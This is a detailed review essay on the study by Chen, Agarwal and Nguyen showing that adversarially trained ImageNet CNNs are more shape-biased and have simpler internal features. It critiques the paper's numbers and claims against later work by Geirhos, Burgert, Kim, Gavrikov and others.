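# The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet networks: the study by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen

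## The question and the networks compared

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers withstand small, deliberate alterations of their input. It also changes how a classifier recognises ordinary objects. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen of Auburn University studied that change by comparing an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of three well-known network designs. They reported that the adversarially trained versions rely more on an object's shape and less on its surface texture, and that their internal units respond to simpler patterns.

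The study first appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2020 as *Intriguing generalization and simplicity of adversarially trained neural networks*, with Agarwal as first author. The authors later renamed it and put Chen first. Their code repository has an asterisk beside all three names, which usually means equal contribution. The six arXiv versions differ in content. Unlike the 2021 text, the last version, from September 2022, has results for AdvProp, a training method that mixes ordinary and altered images. The work seems never to have been published in a journal or at a conference, and Chen and colleagues cite it in the repository only as a preprint. The last version uses Elsevier's journal template, with placeholder text still in it, so they probably prepared a journal submission at some point.

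### Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its standard benchmark has 1,000 classes, some of them hard to tell apart (roughly 150 are four-legged species). A classifier trained on it assigns each photograph a probability for every class. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the most probable class is correct. The classifiers in this study are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. On the common account, early layers respond to edges, and later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and finally into objects such as cars.

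Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested that account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2019. They used style transfer, an algorithm that gives one picture the surface look of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images. In 1,200 of them, the shape comes from one object class and the texture from another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In the other 80, both come from the same class. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of 16 categories, after being told that no answer was right or wrong. Four CNNs classified the same images.

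Geirhos and colleagues kept only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The shape bias is the share of these answers that matched the shape, and the texture bias is the remainder. The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Networks probably learn to rely on texture because it is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to hold the outline of an animal, still has the right class among its five most probable for 70.0% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Even after training on these images, the small-patch network had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the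 repainted set reached a shape bias of 81%, so the texture bias comes from the training images and not from the architecture.

They also made the stronger claim that a shape bias makes a network more robust. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images performed better under almost every distortion they tried, except blurring, though it had not trained on any of them. This is suggestive, but repainting a training set changes more than the shape bias, and Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, later found that no single bias of this kind explains how well a network generalises. In 2020 the claim was still a natural reason to look at networks made robust by other means.

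### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In a well-known case from 2014, changes too small to notice turned a school bus into an "ostrich" for the best networks of the day. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

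Here x is an image from the training set 𝒟, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The formula minimizes the average loss on the unmodified photographs and does not constrain the loss on images close to them.

Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, adds a second problem inside the first:

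$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\Delta\in\mathcal{P}} L(\theta,x+\Delta,y)\Big]$$

Δ is a change to the image, and 𝒫 is the set of permitted changes. The network must now keep its loss low on the worst permitted version of each photograph. Chen and colleagues permitted any Δ with an L2 norm of at most 3. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

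Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name here climbs the loss:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. This gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest.
2. Move the image a distance of 0.5 in that direction.
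3. If the image is now more than 3 away from the original photograph, pull it back to a distance of exactly 3. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until there have been seven steps, then update the weights on the resulting image, with the original label.

Seven steps of 0.5 add up to 3.5, so the attack can just reach the limit of 3. The limit is tight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly over them moves each one by less than 0.008, or about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A real attack spreads its changes less evenly, but they remain faint.

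The method is computationally demanding, since every weight update needs seven extra gradient computations. The resulting robustness covers small L2 changes of the sort that PGD finds, and whether it extends to anything else has to be tested.

### What was already known, and the three questions

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already reported that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape. Chen and colleagues describe this as a finding on smaller datasets, such as CIFAR-10, and argue that it need not carry over to ImageNet. That example makes the gap between the datasets look wide, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels on a side.

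Zhang and Zhu used three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and Caltech-256 (30,607 images in 257 categories). Their main tests used repainted images and images cut into patches and shuffled. They left CIFAR-10 out of these tests because its pictures are too small, so the evidence from them comes from Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256. For those two datasets, the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

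Zhang and Zhu trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on each dataset, nine of them adversarially. The other two were an ordinary network and a deliberately underfitted one. The underfitted network served as a control, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and a weaker network might behave differently for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu took the images that each network labelled correctly and repainted them. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary network got 7.25% of the repainted images right and the underfitted one 7.16%, against 15% to 21% for the adversarially trained networks. The gap was much smaller on Caltech-256, with 16.83% for the ordinary network against roughly 20% to 23%. Shuffling patches of the images, which keeps texture but destroys shape, mostly lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks more.

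The direction of the effect was therefore already known, including for networks with some ImageNet training. But Zhang and Zhu had not trained networks adversarially on ImageNet itself, with its 1,000 classes. They had also taken their textures from paintings. Because a painting's texture doesn't suggest a different class, their tests show how well a network classifies images without texture cues, but not which cue it follows when shape and texture suggest different classes. They also studied only one architecture, and only through its accuracy and maps of the pixels that most affect its output.

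Chen and colleagues asked three questions to address these gaps. The first is whether adversarially trained ImageNet networks rely more on shape than on texture. The answer wasn't obvious, partly because training on ImageNet so strongly favours the use of texture, and because other researchers had found such networks useful for synthesising images, which suggests that they hold a lot of information about texture. The second question is whether networks that rely more on shape also perform better on unfamiliar kinds of image. This extends the claim of Geirhos and colleagues to networks that weren't trained with shape in mind.

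The third question is how adversarial training changes the hidden units to make a network shape-biased and robust. This wording presupposes that the answer to the first question is yes. Answering it also requires establishing a cause, which is harder than establishing a difference between two networks.

The interest in hidden units follows from Nguyen's earlier work. In 2015 Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published "fooling images", patterns that mean nothing to a person but that an ImageNet network assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. Some contain little more than the right texture, such as the alternating yellow and black stripes that a network classifies as "school bus". To find out what individual units detect, Nguyen later synthesised images that strongly activate them, and argued that a single unit can respond to several quite different kinds of picture. Chen, Agarwal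 and Nguyen combined both interests in the 2020 study, examining what a more robust network relies on and how varied the inputs each of its units responds to are.

### The six networks

The three designs are AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, and two deeper networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues call the ordinary version of each S, for standard, and the adversarially trained version R, for robust. They downloaded the standard networks from the public collection of the PyTorch software library and trained the robust ones themselves for 90 passes through the data. The two versions of each design may therefore differ in training details other than the use of altered images.

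The last version gives these top-1 accuracies on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, first clean and then under the same seven-step attack that the robust networks trained against:

| Network | Clean images (%) | Attacked images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, standard | 56.52 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, robust | 39.83 | 22.27 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 69.78 | 0.08 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 43.57 | 31.23 |
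| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 57.90 | 36.11 |

The attack reduces the accuracy of every standard network to almost zero. The robust networks keep more than half of their clean accuracy, but that clean accuracy is 17 to 26 points lower than that of their standard counterparts. GoogLeNet loses the most clean accuracy, and its lead over AlexNet shrinks from 13 points between the standard versions to fewer than four between the robust ones.

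This loss of accuracy makes a direct comparison difficult. If the robust ResNet-50 scores lower than its twin on shuffled photographs, it might need intact shapes, or it might only have been worse on the same photographs before they were shuffled. For most of their tests on altered photographs, Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the images that both networks in a pair label correctly when unaltered. This leaves 17,693 images for AlexNet, 20,238 for GoogLeNet and 27,343 for ResNet-50. Both networks then start at 100% accuracy, so any gap between them comes from the alteration. Their repository lists the file names in each subset, so others can rerun the tests on the same photographs.

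The selection affects the two networks unequally, though. Their accuracy on the full set implies that the standard ResNet-50 labels about 38,100 photographs correctly and the robust one about 28,950. The matched subset contains 94% of the photographs the robust network gets right but only 72% of those the standard one does. For the standard GoogLeNet, the share is 58%. Of the photographs excluded because only one network labels them correctly, most are ones the standard network gets right. If texture is the main clue in some of these, as seems likely, the remaining photographs suit the robust network somewhat better than ImageNet as a whole does.

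The study also contains an error in how it reports the attack results. The attacked accuracies above reappear, to the second decimal, in a later table whose caption restricts it to the matched subsets, but they can't be right for both sets of images. If the robust ResNet-50 withstands the attack on 36.11% of all 50,000 photographs, that is about 18,050 images. At most about 1,600 of them can lie outside the matched subset, because the network labels no more than that correctly there even without an attack. Its accuracy under attack on the matched subset would then be at least 60%. The paper's description of the procedure fits the full set, so the later table probably understates how well the robust networks withstand the attack on the matched images.

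## Tests of shape against texture

### The cue-conflict scores

To see which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, Chen and colleagues reused the 1,200 images of Geirhos and colleagues in which the two cues conflict. They scored each network in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
2. Group the relevant classes into 16 broad categories, such as cat, clock and elephant, and average the probabilities within each. The category with the highest average is the network's answer.
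3. Keep only the images for which the answer matches the shape or the texture, and work out the shape bias from those.

Averaging stops a category from winning just because it covers many classes, but it can also give a low score to a category when the network is confident in one of its classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. If a network assigns 90% probability to one breed and none to the others, the dog category averages less than 1%. A category of two classes with 2% in total averages 1%, so it scores higher.

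The third step left between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 images, depending on the network. Shape bias is calculated only on these images, so it can rise because a network gives more shape answers or just because it gives fewer texture answers. For example, a hypothetical network that gives 210 shape answers, 590 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 210 out of 800, or 26%. If adversarial training changes the counts to 470, 230 and 500, the shape bias becomes 470 out of 700, or 67%. It would also be 67% if the network still gave 210 shape answers but only 105 texture answers.

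The actual scores are the same in the 2021 and 2022 versions of the study:

| Design | Shape bias, standard (%) | Shape bias, robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 26.39 | 65.32 |
| GoogLeNet | 25.08 | 65.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.20 | 70.36 |
| Mean | 24.56 | 67.08 |

The mean shape bias rises by a factor of 2.7. Chen and colleagues mistakenly give the same factor for the fall in texture bias, but texture bias falls from 75.4% to 32.9%, a factor of 2.3.

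Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen don't report how many images each network kept, but the range, 669 to 877, is enough to show that the robust networks give more shape answers. The standard ResNet-50 gave at most 195 (22.20% of 877), and the robust one gave at least 470 (70.36% of 669). For the other two designs, the robust network gave nearly twice as many shape answers as the standard one, even in the least favourable case.

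*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested other networks on the same images but reported accuracy instead of shape bias. Accuracy is the share of all images for which the answer matches the shape, so answers that match neither cue count as errors, whereas shape bias ignores them. (The paper's percentages fit whole numbers of images only if the total is 1,280, so it probably kept the 80 images without a conflict.) Even people, who have a shape bias of 95.9%, have an accuracy of only 77.55%, because they rarely pick the texture but quite often give an answer that matches neither cue.

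On this stricter score, ResNet-50 rises from 17.42% to 43.98% with the kind of training Chen and colleagues used, an L2 limit of 3, but remains well below people. A smaller ResNet and a wider one improve by about as much. So does a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any single pixel value rather than the overall distance; it reaches 43.05%. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested transformers, which use attention where CNNs mainly use sliding filters. The smallest rises from 25.55% to 46.80%, and the largest robust one reaches 48.83%. The shift therefore doesn't depend on convolution or on the three designs in the original study.

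### Is it the adversarial images or the strength of the attack?

The last version of the study adds two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, not to defend against attacks. The network trains on each photograph together with an adversarial copy of it. Both pass through the same filters but separate normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for ordinary photographs.

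Chen and colleagues call their two networks PGD1 and PGD5. Texture bias falls from 77.79% in the standard ResNet-50 to 68.24% in PGD1, 63.11% in PGD5 and 29.63% in the fully robust network. They describe the four networks as a series with increasing adversarial perturbation and decreasing real data, and call the fall in texture bias strong evidence that real ImageNet images induce a texture bias and adversarial images a shape bias.

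The series fits that claim but doesn't isolate the cause. AdvProp adds adversarial copies without removing any photographs, so unaltered images make up 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the training data in the four networks. By far the largest drop, 33 points, comes at the last step, which removes the unaltered images. But that step also changes the attack and removes the separate normalisation layers.

There is better evidence in Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, who scored twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the cue-conflict images. Seven of them differ in the L2 limit of the training attack:

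| L2 limit in training | Shape bias (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 22.2 |
| 0.05 | 26.8 |
| 0.25 | 37.9 |
| 1 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 68.8 |
| 5 | 73.8 |

Madry's form of adversarial training uses only altered photographs at all of these limits, but the network trained on the faintest alterations is almost as texture-biased as the ordinary one. The strength of the alterations matters most, and replacing real images with adversarial ones does little by itself. The score at a limit of 3 is close to the 70.36% that Chen and colleagues found for a network they trained themselves.

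Chen and colleagues describe PGD1 and PGD5, the attacks used to train the AdvProp networks, as L2 attacks with limits of 1 and 5, but the 1 and 5 are most likely numbers of steps. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the same names for attacks of one and five steps, and reports that ResNet-50s trained with them reach 77.5% and 77.0% on ImageNet. The networks of Chen and colleagues have nearly the same accuracies, 77.31% and 77.01%. The order of the series may well still be correct, since Xie and colleagues paired their one-step attack with a limit of one brightness level per pixel and their five-step attack with a limit of four.

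The accuracy under attack is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues report 69.02% for PGD1 and 73.55% for PGD5, about twice the robust network's 36.11%. On these figures, an attack that lowers the robust network's accuracy by 22 points lowers PGD5's by fewer than four. This would be a very surprising result for a method that wasn't meant as a defence, but they give it only one sentence.

According to the caption, all the networks faced the same seven-step attack with a limit of 3. One possible explanation is that the attack targeted the layers for adversarial images while the answer came from the layers for ordinary ones. Another is that the scales didn't match. Xie and colleagues measure pixel values from 0 to 255, and a total distance of 3 is tiny on that scale. I can't tell from the text which explanation, if either, is right. I would not rely on these two numbers until someone reruns the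 test.

### Images with one cue removed

Cue-conflict images show whether a network follows shape or texture when both are present. Chen and colleagues also tested how well each network classifies images with one of the cues removed. They made these images from photographs that both the standard and robust versions of an architecture label correctly.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen removed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 patches and shuffling them. To remove texture, they made three other sets of images: stylised, black-and-white and silhouette. Each stylised image took on the look of a random painting. For the black-and-white images, software reduced the photograph to two tones and traced the result. For the silhouettes, a separate network marked out the object, and any answer within the right broad category counted as correct. They used the silhouettes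 as the network produced them, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had selected and corrected theirs by hand.

| Network | Scrambled (%) | Stylised (%) | Black and white (%) | Silhouette (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, standard | 34.59 | 6.31 | 20.08 | 7.72 |
| AlexNet, robust | 16.92 | 9.11 | 35.25 | 9.30 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 49.74 | 13.74 | 43.48 | 10.17 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 31.15 | 12.54 | 44.55 | 24.12 |
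| ResNet-50, standard | 58.04 | 10.68 | 16.96 | 3.95 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 34.46 | 15.62 | 53.89 | 22.30 |

The scrambled column averages the three grids. In every pair, the standard network is 1.6 to 2.0 times as accurate on these images as its robust counterpart. In the last version, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of the robust networks' "exclusive reliance on shapes". The word "exclusive", which is not in the 2021 text, is too strong, because the robust networks still label 17% to 34% of the scrambled images correctly, and about a third of their counted answers on the cue-conflict images follow the texture.

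The robust networks beat the standard ones in eight of nine comparisons on the three texture-less sets. Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three sets, but in their table the standard GoogLeNet scores 13.74% on stylised images and the robust one 12.54%. The margins in the other eight comparisons vary widely. On black-and-white images, the robust ResNet-50 leads by 37 points and the robust GoogLeNet by one. With a single network of each kind, a one-point gap could easily come from variation between training runs.

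The silhouette result has the best support from other work. On the original hand-corrected silhouettes, Gavrikov and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.12% to 60.62%. On their stylised images, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 34.38% to 41.75%, but the smallest transformer's fell from 57.75% to 48.75%. Adversarial training therefore does not always improve accuracy on stylised images, even though it shifted the same transformer towards shape on the cue-conflict images.

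### Do cue-conflict images measure texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the original experiment. The texture in a cue-conflict image includes colour and bits of outline, so a "texture" answer may be based on either. The texture also covers the background, so the texture class takes up more of the image than the shape class. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

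The last objection affects only the comparison with people. The other two apply equally to both networks in a pair, since both see the same images. An excess of texture therefore can't easily explain a gap of 40 points or more between them, though it could partly explain why the standard networks score low. If the texture cue contains pieces of outline, the robust networks may have shifted away from small details in general, not only texture.

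Burgert and colleagues prefer to weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs, most of which a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they shuffled a 3 by 3 grid of patches, which breaks up the overall outline, but only 28% when they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object. People kept 76% with the 6 by 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs depend mainly on local shape.

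The gap between 80% and 28% is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing leaves about half of an image's fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of its edge structure. The 80% also depends on the choice of easy photographs. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. These results still indicate that the network relies more on shape than on texture, but the effect of losing texture is no longer minor.

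The shape test used by Burgert and colleagues is the same operation as the scrambled-patch test of Chen and colleagues, but the two groups interpret it in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues attribute what the standard network still gets right after shuffling to texture, while Burgert and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to the missing shape. The results themselves are similar. In a further test by Burgert and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 kept 92%, 55% and 7% of its accuracy on 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 grids of patches, an average of 51%, compared with the 58% that Chen and colleagues report for the same grids. The 7% is hard to reconcile with a network that relies mainly on texture, since the patches in the 8×8 grid are 28 pixels wide and still contain plenty of texture.

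Shuffling also creates new edges where the patches meet. When Burgert and colleagues pasted only those edges onto unshuffled photographs, accuracy on the finest grid fell to 54%. Nobody has run this control on a robust network, so some of the gap between standard and robust networks on scrambled images may come from a different sensitivity to grid lines. With that reservation, the comparison shows under either reading that robust networks depend more than standard ones on how the parts of an image fit together. It is much weaker evidence that standard networks depend on texture.

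Burgert and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, but Kim and colleagues did, and their results are the most direct challenge to the study by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen. They object that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. People in their survey identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also object that the ratio does not show how often a network recognises either cue, and that restricting networks to 16 categories can turn a second or third choice into the answer.

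Neither of the last two objections overturns the result for robust networks. The counts above show that the higher ratio doesn't come only from a loss of texture answers. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 classes as answers, the shift toward shape grew, with a shape bias of 18% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 86% for the one trained with a limit of 3. These percentages are based on fewer images, because far fewer answers match either cue under that rule.

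Kim and colleagues then built a test with 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. A network scores 1 if the correct class is its first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. The ordinary ResNet-50 averages 0.563 on shape and 0.568 on texture. The network trained with a limit of 3 averages 0.492 and 0.498. Both scores fall by about 0.07, so the balance between them barely changes. Across all twelve adversarially trained networks, the change in preference was not significant on this test (p = 0.489) but was highly significant on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005).

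They count this in favour of their test because adversarial training isn't meant to improve the perception of shape and so needn't change the preference. But Chen and colleagues set out to discover whether it does, and an expectation fixed in advance can't settle which test is right. The two tests also measure different things. Each of the new images contains only one cue, so the score measures how well a network recognises that cue alone, not which cue it follows when they conflict. A robust network can follow shape more often in a conflict without being any better at recognising a bare contour.

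Results also depend on the kind of shape image. Robust networks mostly do better on silhouettes and two-tone pictures, which have large filled areas, but contours are thin lines. Gavrikov and colleagues had already tested ResNet-50 on edge drawings, where adversarial training raised accuracy only from 23.75% to 25.62%, compared with 87.12% for people.

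## What changes in the filters and neurons

Shape bias describes only a network's answers, so Chen and colleagues also examined the filters and channels of the six networks to find out what adversarial training changes inside them. A channel, which they also call a neuron, is the output of one filter across the whole image. They reported three changes, which they called simplicity biases: smoother filters, more channels that respond to colours and textures instead of objects, and channels that each respond to fewer kinds of input. The numbers for all three are the same in the 2021 and 2022 versions.

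### Smoother filters

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at that position and adds up the products. Total variation measures how much neighbouring weights differ. In its simplest form it is

$$TV(w)=\sum_{i,j}|w_{i+1,j}-w_{i,j}|+|w_{i,j+1}-w_{i,j}|$$

A two-by-two filter with rows 1, 1 and 0, 0 has a total variation of 2, because its weights differ only from top to bottom, once in each column. Rearranging the same weights into rows 1, 0 and 0, 1 raises the total variation to 4, because every neighbouring pair now differs.

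| Design | Mean total variation, standard | Mean total variation, robust | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | −42% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | −38% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | +9% |

Chen and colleagues write that robust filters are much smoother on average, and smoother in almost all layers. The mean over the three designs is smoother, but AlexNet dominates that mean. ResNet-50's filters become rougher on average. Its first layer becomes smoother, so some of its later layers must become rougher. Only the narrower claim that adversarial training smooths the first layer holds for all three designs.

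The first layer matters most for noise because it is the only one that works directly on pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 102, and noise shifts each independently by about 5. A smooth filter with weights 1 and 1 outputs 202, and a rough one with weights 1 and −1 outputs −2. The noise shifts both outputs by about 7, which is small compared with 202 but more than three times the size of −2. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so smooth filters tend to have this advantage.

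Chen and colleagues tested the idea on AlexNet. They ran photographs through the standard and robust versions, with and without mild Gaussian noise (a small random change to every pixel value), and compared the total variation of each channel. The noise made most first-layer channels rougher in the standard network but barely changed them in the robust network, even though the robust network had never trained on this noise. Robust channels also changed less in the later layers, but the difference between the networks was smaller.

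This is good evidence that the first layer of the robust AlexNet keeps out noise, but whether smoothness makes a network withstand adversarial attacks is a separate question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested that more directly in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they had already noticed that robust networks have smooth first-layer filters. They smoothed the filters of an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours. This raised the network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% under attack.

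Wang and colleagues didn't retrain the later layers, which had learned to work with the original filters, so the test may understate how much smooth filters contribute to robustness. But the test leaves most of the robustness unexplained.

Chen and colleagues also describe the robust first-layer filters as less diverse, because many edge detectors that are colourful in the standard AlexNet are black and white in the robust one. They judged this by eye, in one layer. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, measured the 3 by 3 filters of 71 robust networks and of ordinary networks with the same architectures, and found the robust filters more diverse. In the deepest layers, many ordinary filters looked like simple blurs, while the robust ones had more structure. Blurs are very smooth filters, so having fewer of them could be why the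 average for ResNet-50 rises. The evidence is thin, though, because the differences were large on CIFAR-10 but very small on ImageNet.

### From objects to colours and textures

To find out what each channel responds to, Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection (NetDissect), with code built on that of Bolei Zhou, one of its developers. The method relies on Broden, a collection of about 60,000 images in which people have marked the regions that show each concept. The roughly 1,400 concepts fall into six categories: object, part, scene, texture, colour and material. NetDissect labels a channel in three steps:

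1. Run the images through the network and mark where the channel responds strongly.
2. For each concept, divide the area that the response and the concept share by the total area that either covers. This is the intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
3. Label the channel with the concept that has the highest IoU.

The usual cutoff for calling a channel a detector is an IoU of just 0.04. If a channel's response and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to reach that score.

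Chen and colleagues labelled 1,152 channels in each AlexNet, 5,808 in each GoogLeNet and 3,904 in each ResNet-50. The robust GoogLeNet has 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. The robust AlexNet has 117% more colour detectors and 7% more texture detectors than its standard version, but 28% fewer object detectors. The percentage increases for colour may be large because the standard networks have few colour detectors to begin with. The standard ResNet-50, for example, has only 127. In each design, 10% to 15% of the channels shift to detecting colour or texture, often in the higher layers.

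"Move" is a loose word, because the two versions of a design are trained separately and no channel in one corresponds to a particular channel in the other. The comparison shows only a difference in totals.

The robust AlexNet also detects different kinds of objects. It has 30 fewer channels for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Chen and colleagues call this a shift to simpler objects. It may be the same shift as before, labelled differently, because sky and ceilings are large, even areas, and a channel that responds to any pale, smooth region would overlap with both.

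The robust AlexNet might also have fewer dog detectors just because it is less accurate. Chen and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no underfitted control network like the one Zhang and Zhu used.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen also examined the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted photographs, which has a shape bias of 81.37% and was trained without adversarial examples. Like the robust ResNet-50, it has more colour and texture detectors than the standard network and fewer object and part detectors. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it became texture-biased (79.7%), lost texture detectors and gained object and part detectors.

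So the shift to low-level features isn't unique to adversarial training, and it accompanies the shape bias in both directions. This makes it a less convincing explanation of adversarial robustness. If the shift explained robustness, the network trained on repainted images should also withstand attacks to some degree, but Chen and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Fewer kinds of input

The third change is that fewer different things activate each channel, on average. Chen and colleagues counted the concepts for which each channel had an IoU of at least 0.01, a very low threshold that two regions of 1,000 pixels each reach by sharing 20 pixels. The average was 26.07 concepts in the standard AlexNet and 22.43 in the robust one, a fall of 14%. They saw a similar trend in ResNet-50 and report no result for GoogLeNet.

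Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen illustrate the difference between the robust and standard networks with grids of the 49 training images that most strongly activate a channel. For each layer of AlexNet, they chose the channel with the highest IoU for "striped". The robust network's images show edges in the first layer, vertical bars in the second, and grid patterns and zebras in the fifth. The standard network's images are more mixed, with curly patterns in the fourth layer and dog faces in the fifth.

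Such pictures show what activates a channel most strongly, but not how it responds to the rest of the 1.3 million training images. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Vision Research*), which Nguyen co-authored, demonstrates how misleading such pictures can be. The study compared several measures of how selective a unit is to test the claim in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) that networks trained only to recognise scenes develop units that detect objects.

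One AlexNet unit looks like a near-perfect detector of monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show one. But there were 1,241 monarch images in the test, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. (Monarchs are rare among the 721,536 images, so even a modest error rate has this effect.)

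Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest NetDissect scores for "bus" in three networks and found them no more selective. In another test, people looked at synthetic images made to activate AlexNet units strongly. Fewer than 5% of the units in the fifth convolutional layer had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object.

These results concern standard networks only. The difference between standard and robust networks still holds, because Chen and colleagues applied the same measure to both, but the results change how to interpret it. The 28% fall in "object detectors" is a fall in the number of channels whose activity overlaps slightly more with objects than with anything else. The standard AlexNet probably had few real object detectors.

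Robust channels respond to fewer concepts, but this does not establish Chen and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the space of adversarial inputs that could mislead the network is "strictly smaller". The concept counts cover named concepts in ordinary photographs, whereas an adversarial example is a photograph with a faint change that corresponds to no concept. A channel could respond to a single concept and still react strongly to such a change.

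Recent work offers a better argument for a link between fewer features and robustness. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly, and the small effects add up to a large error in another feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found in small artificial models that adversarial training reduces superposition, and that models with less superposition are generally harder to attack. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used similar models and found that adversarial training drops exactly the features that small changes to the input can disrupt.

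Nobody can count the features of a real image classifier directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that had been trained on ImageNet with L2 perturbation limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders were more accurate on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This fits the lower concept counts in the robust AlexNet. However, they couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes the network robust.

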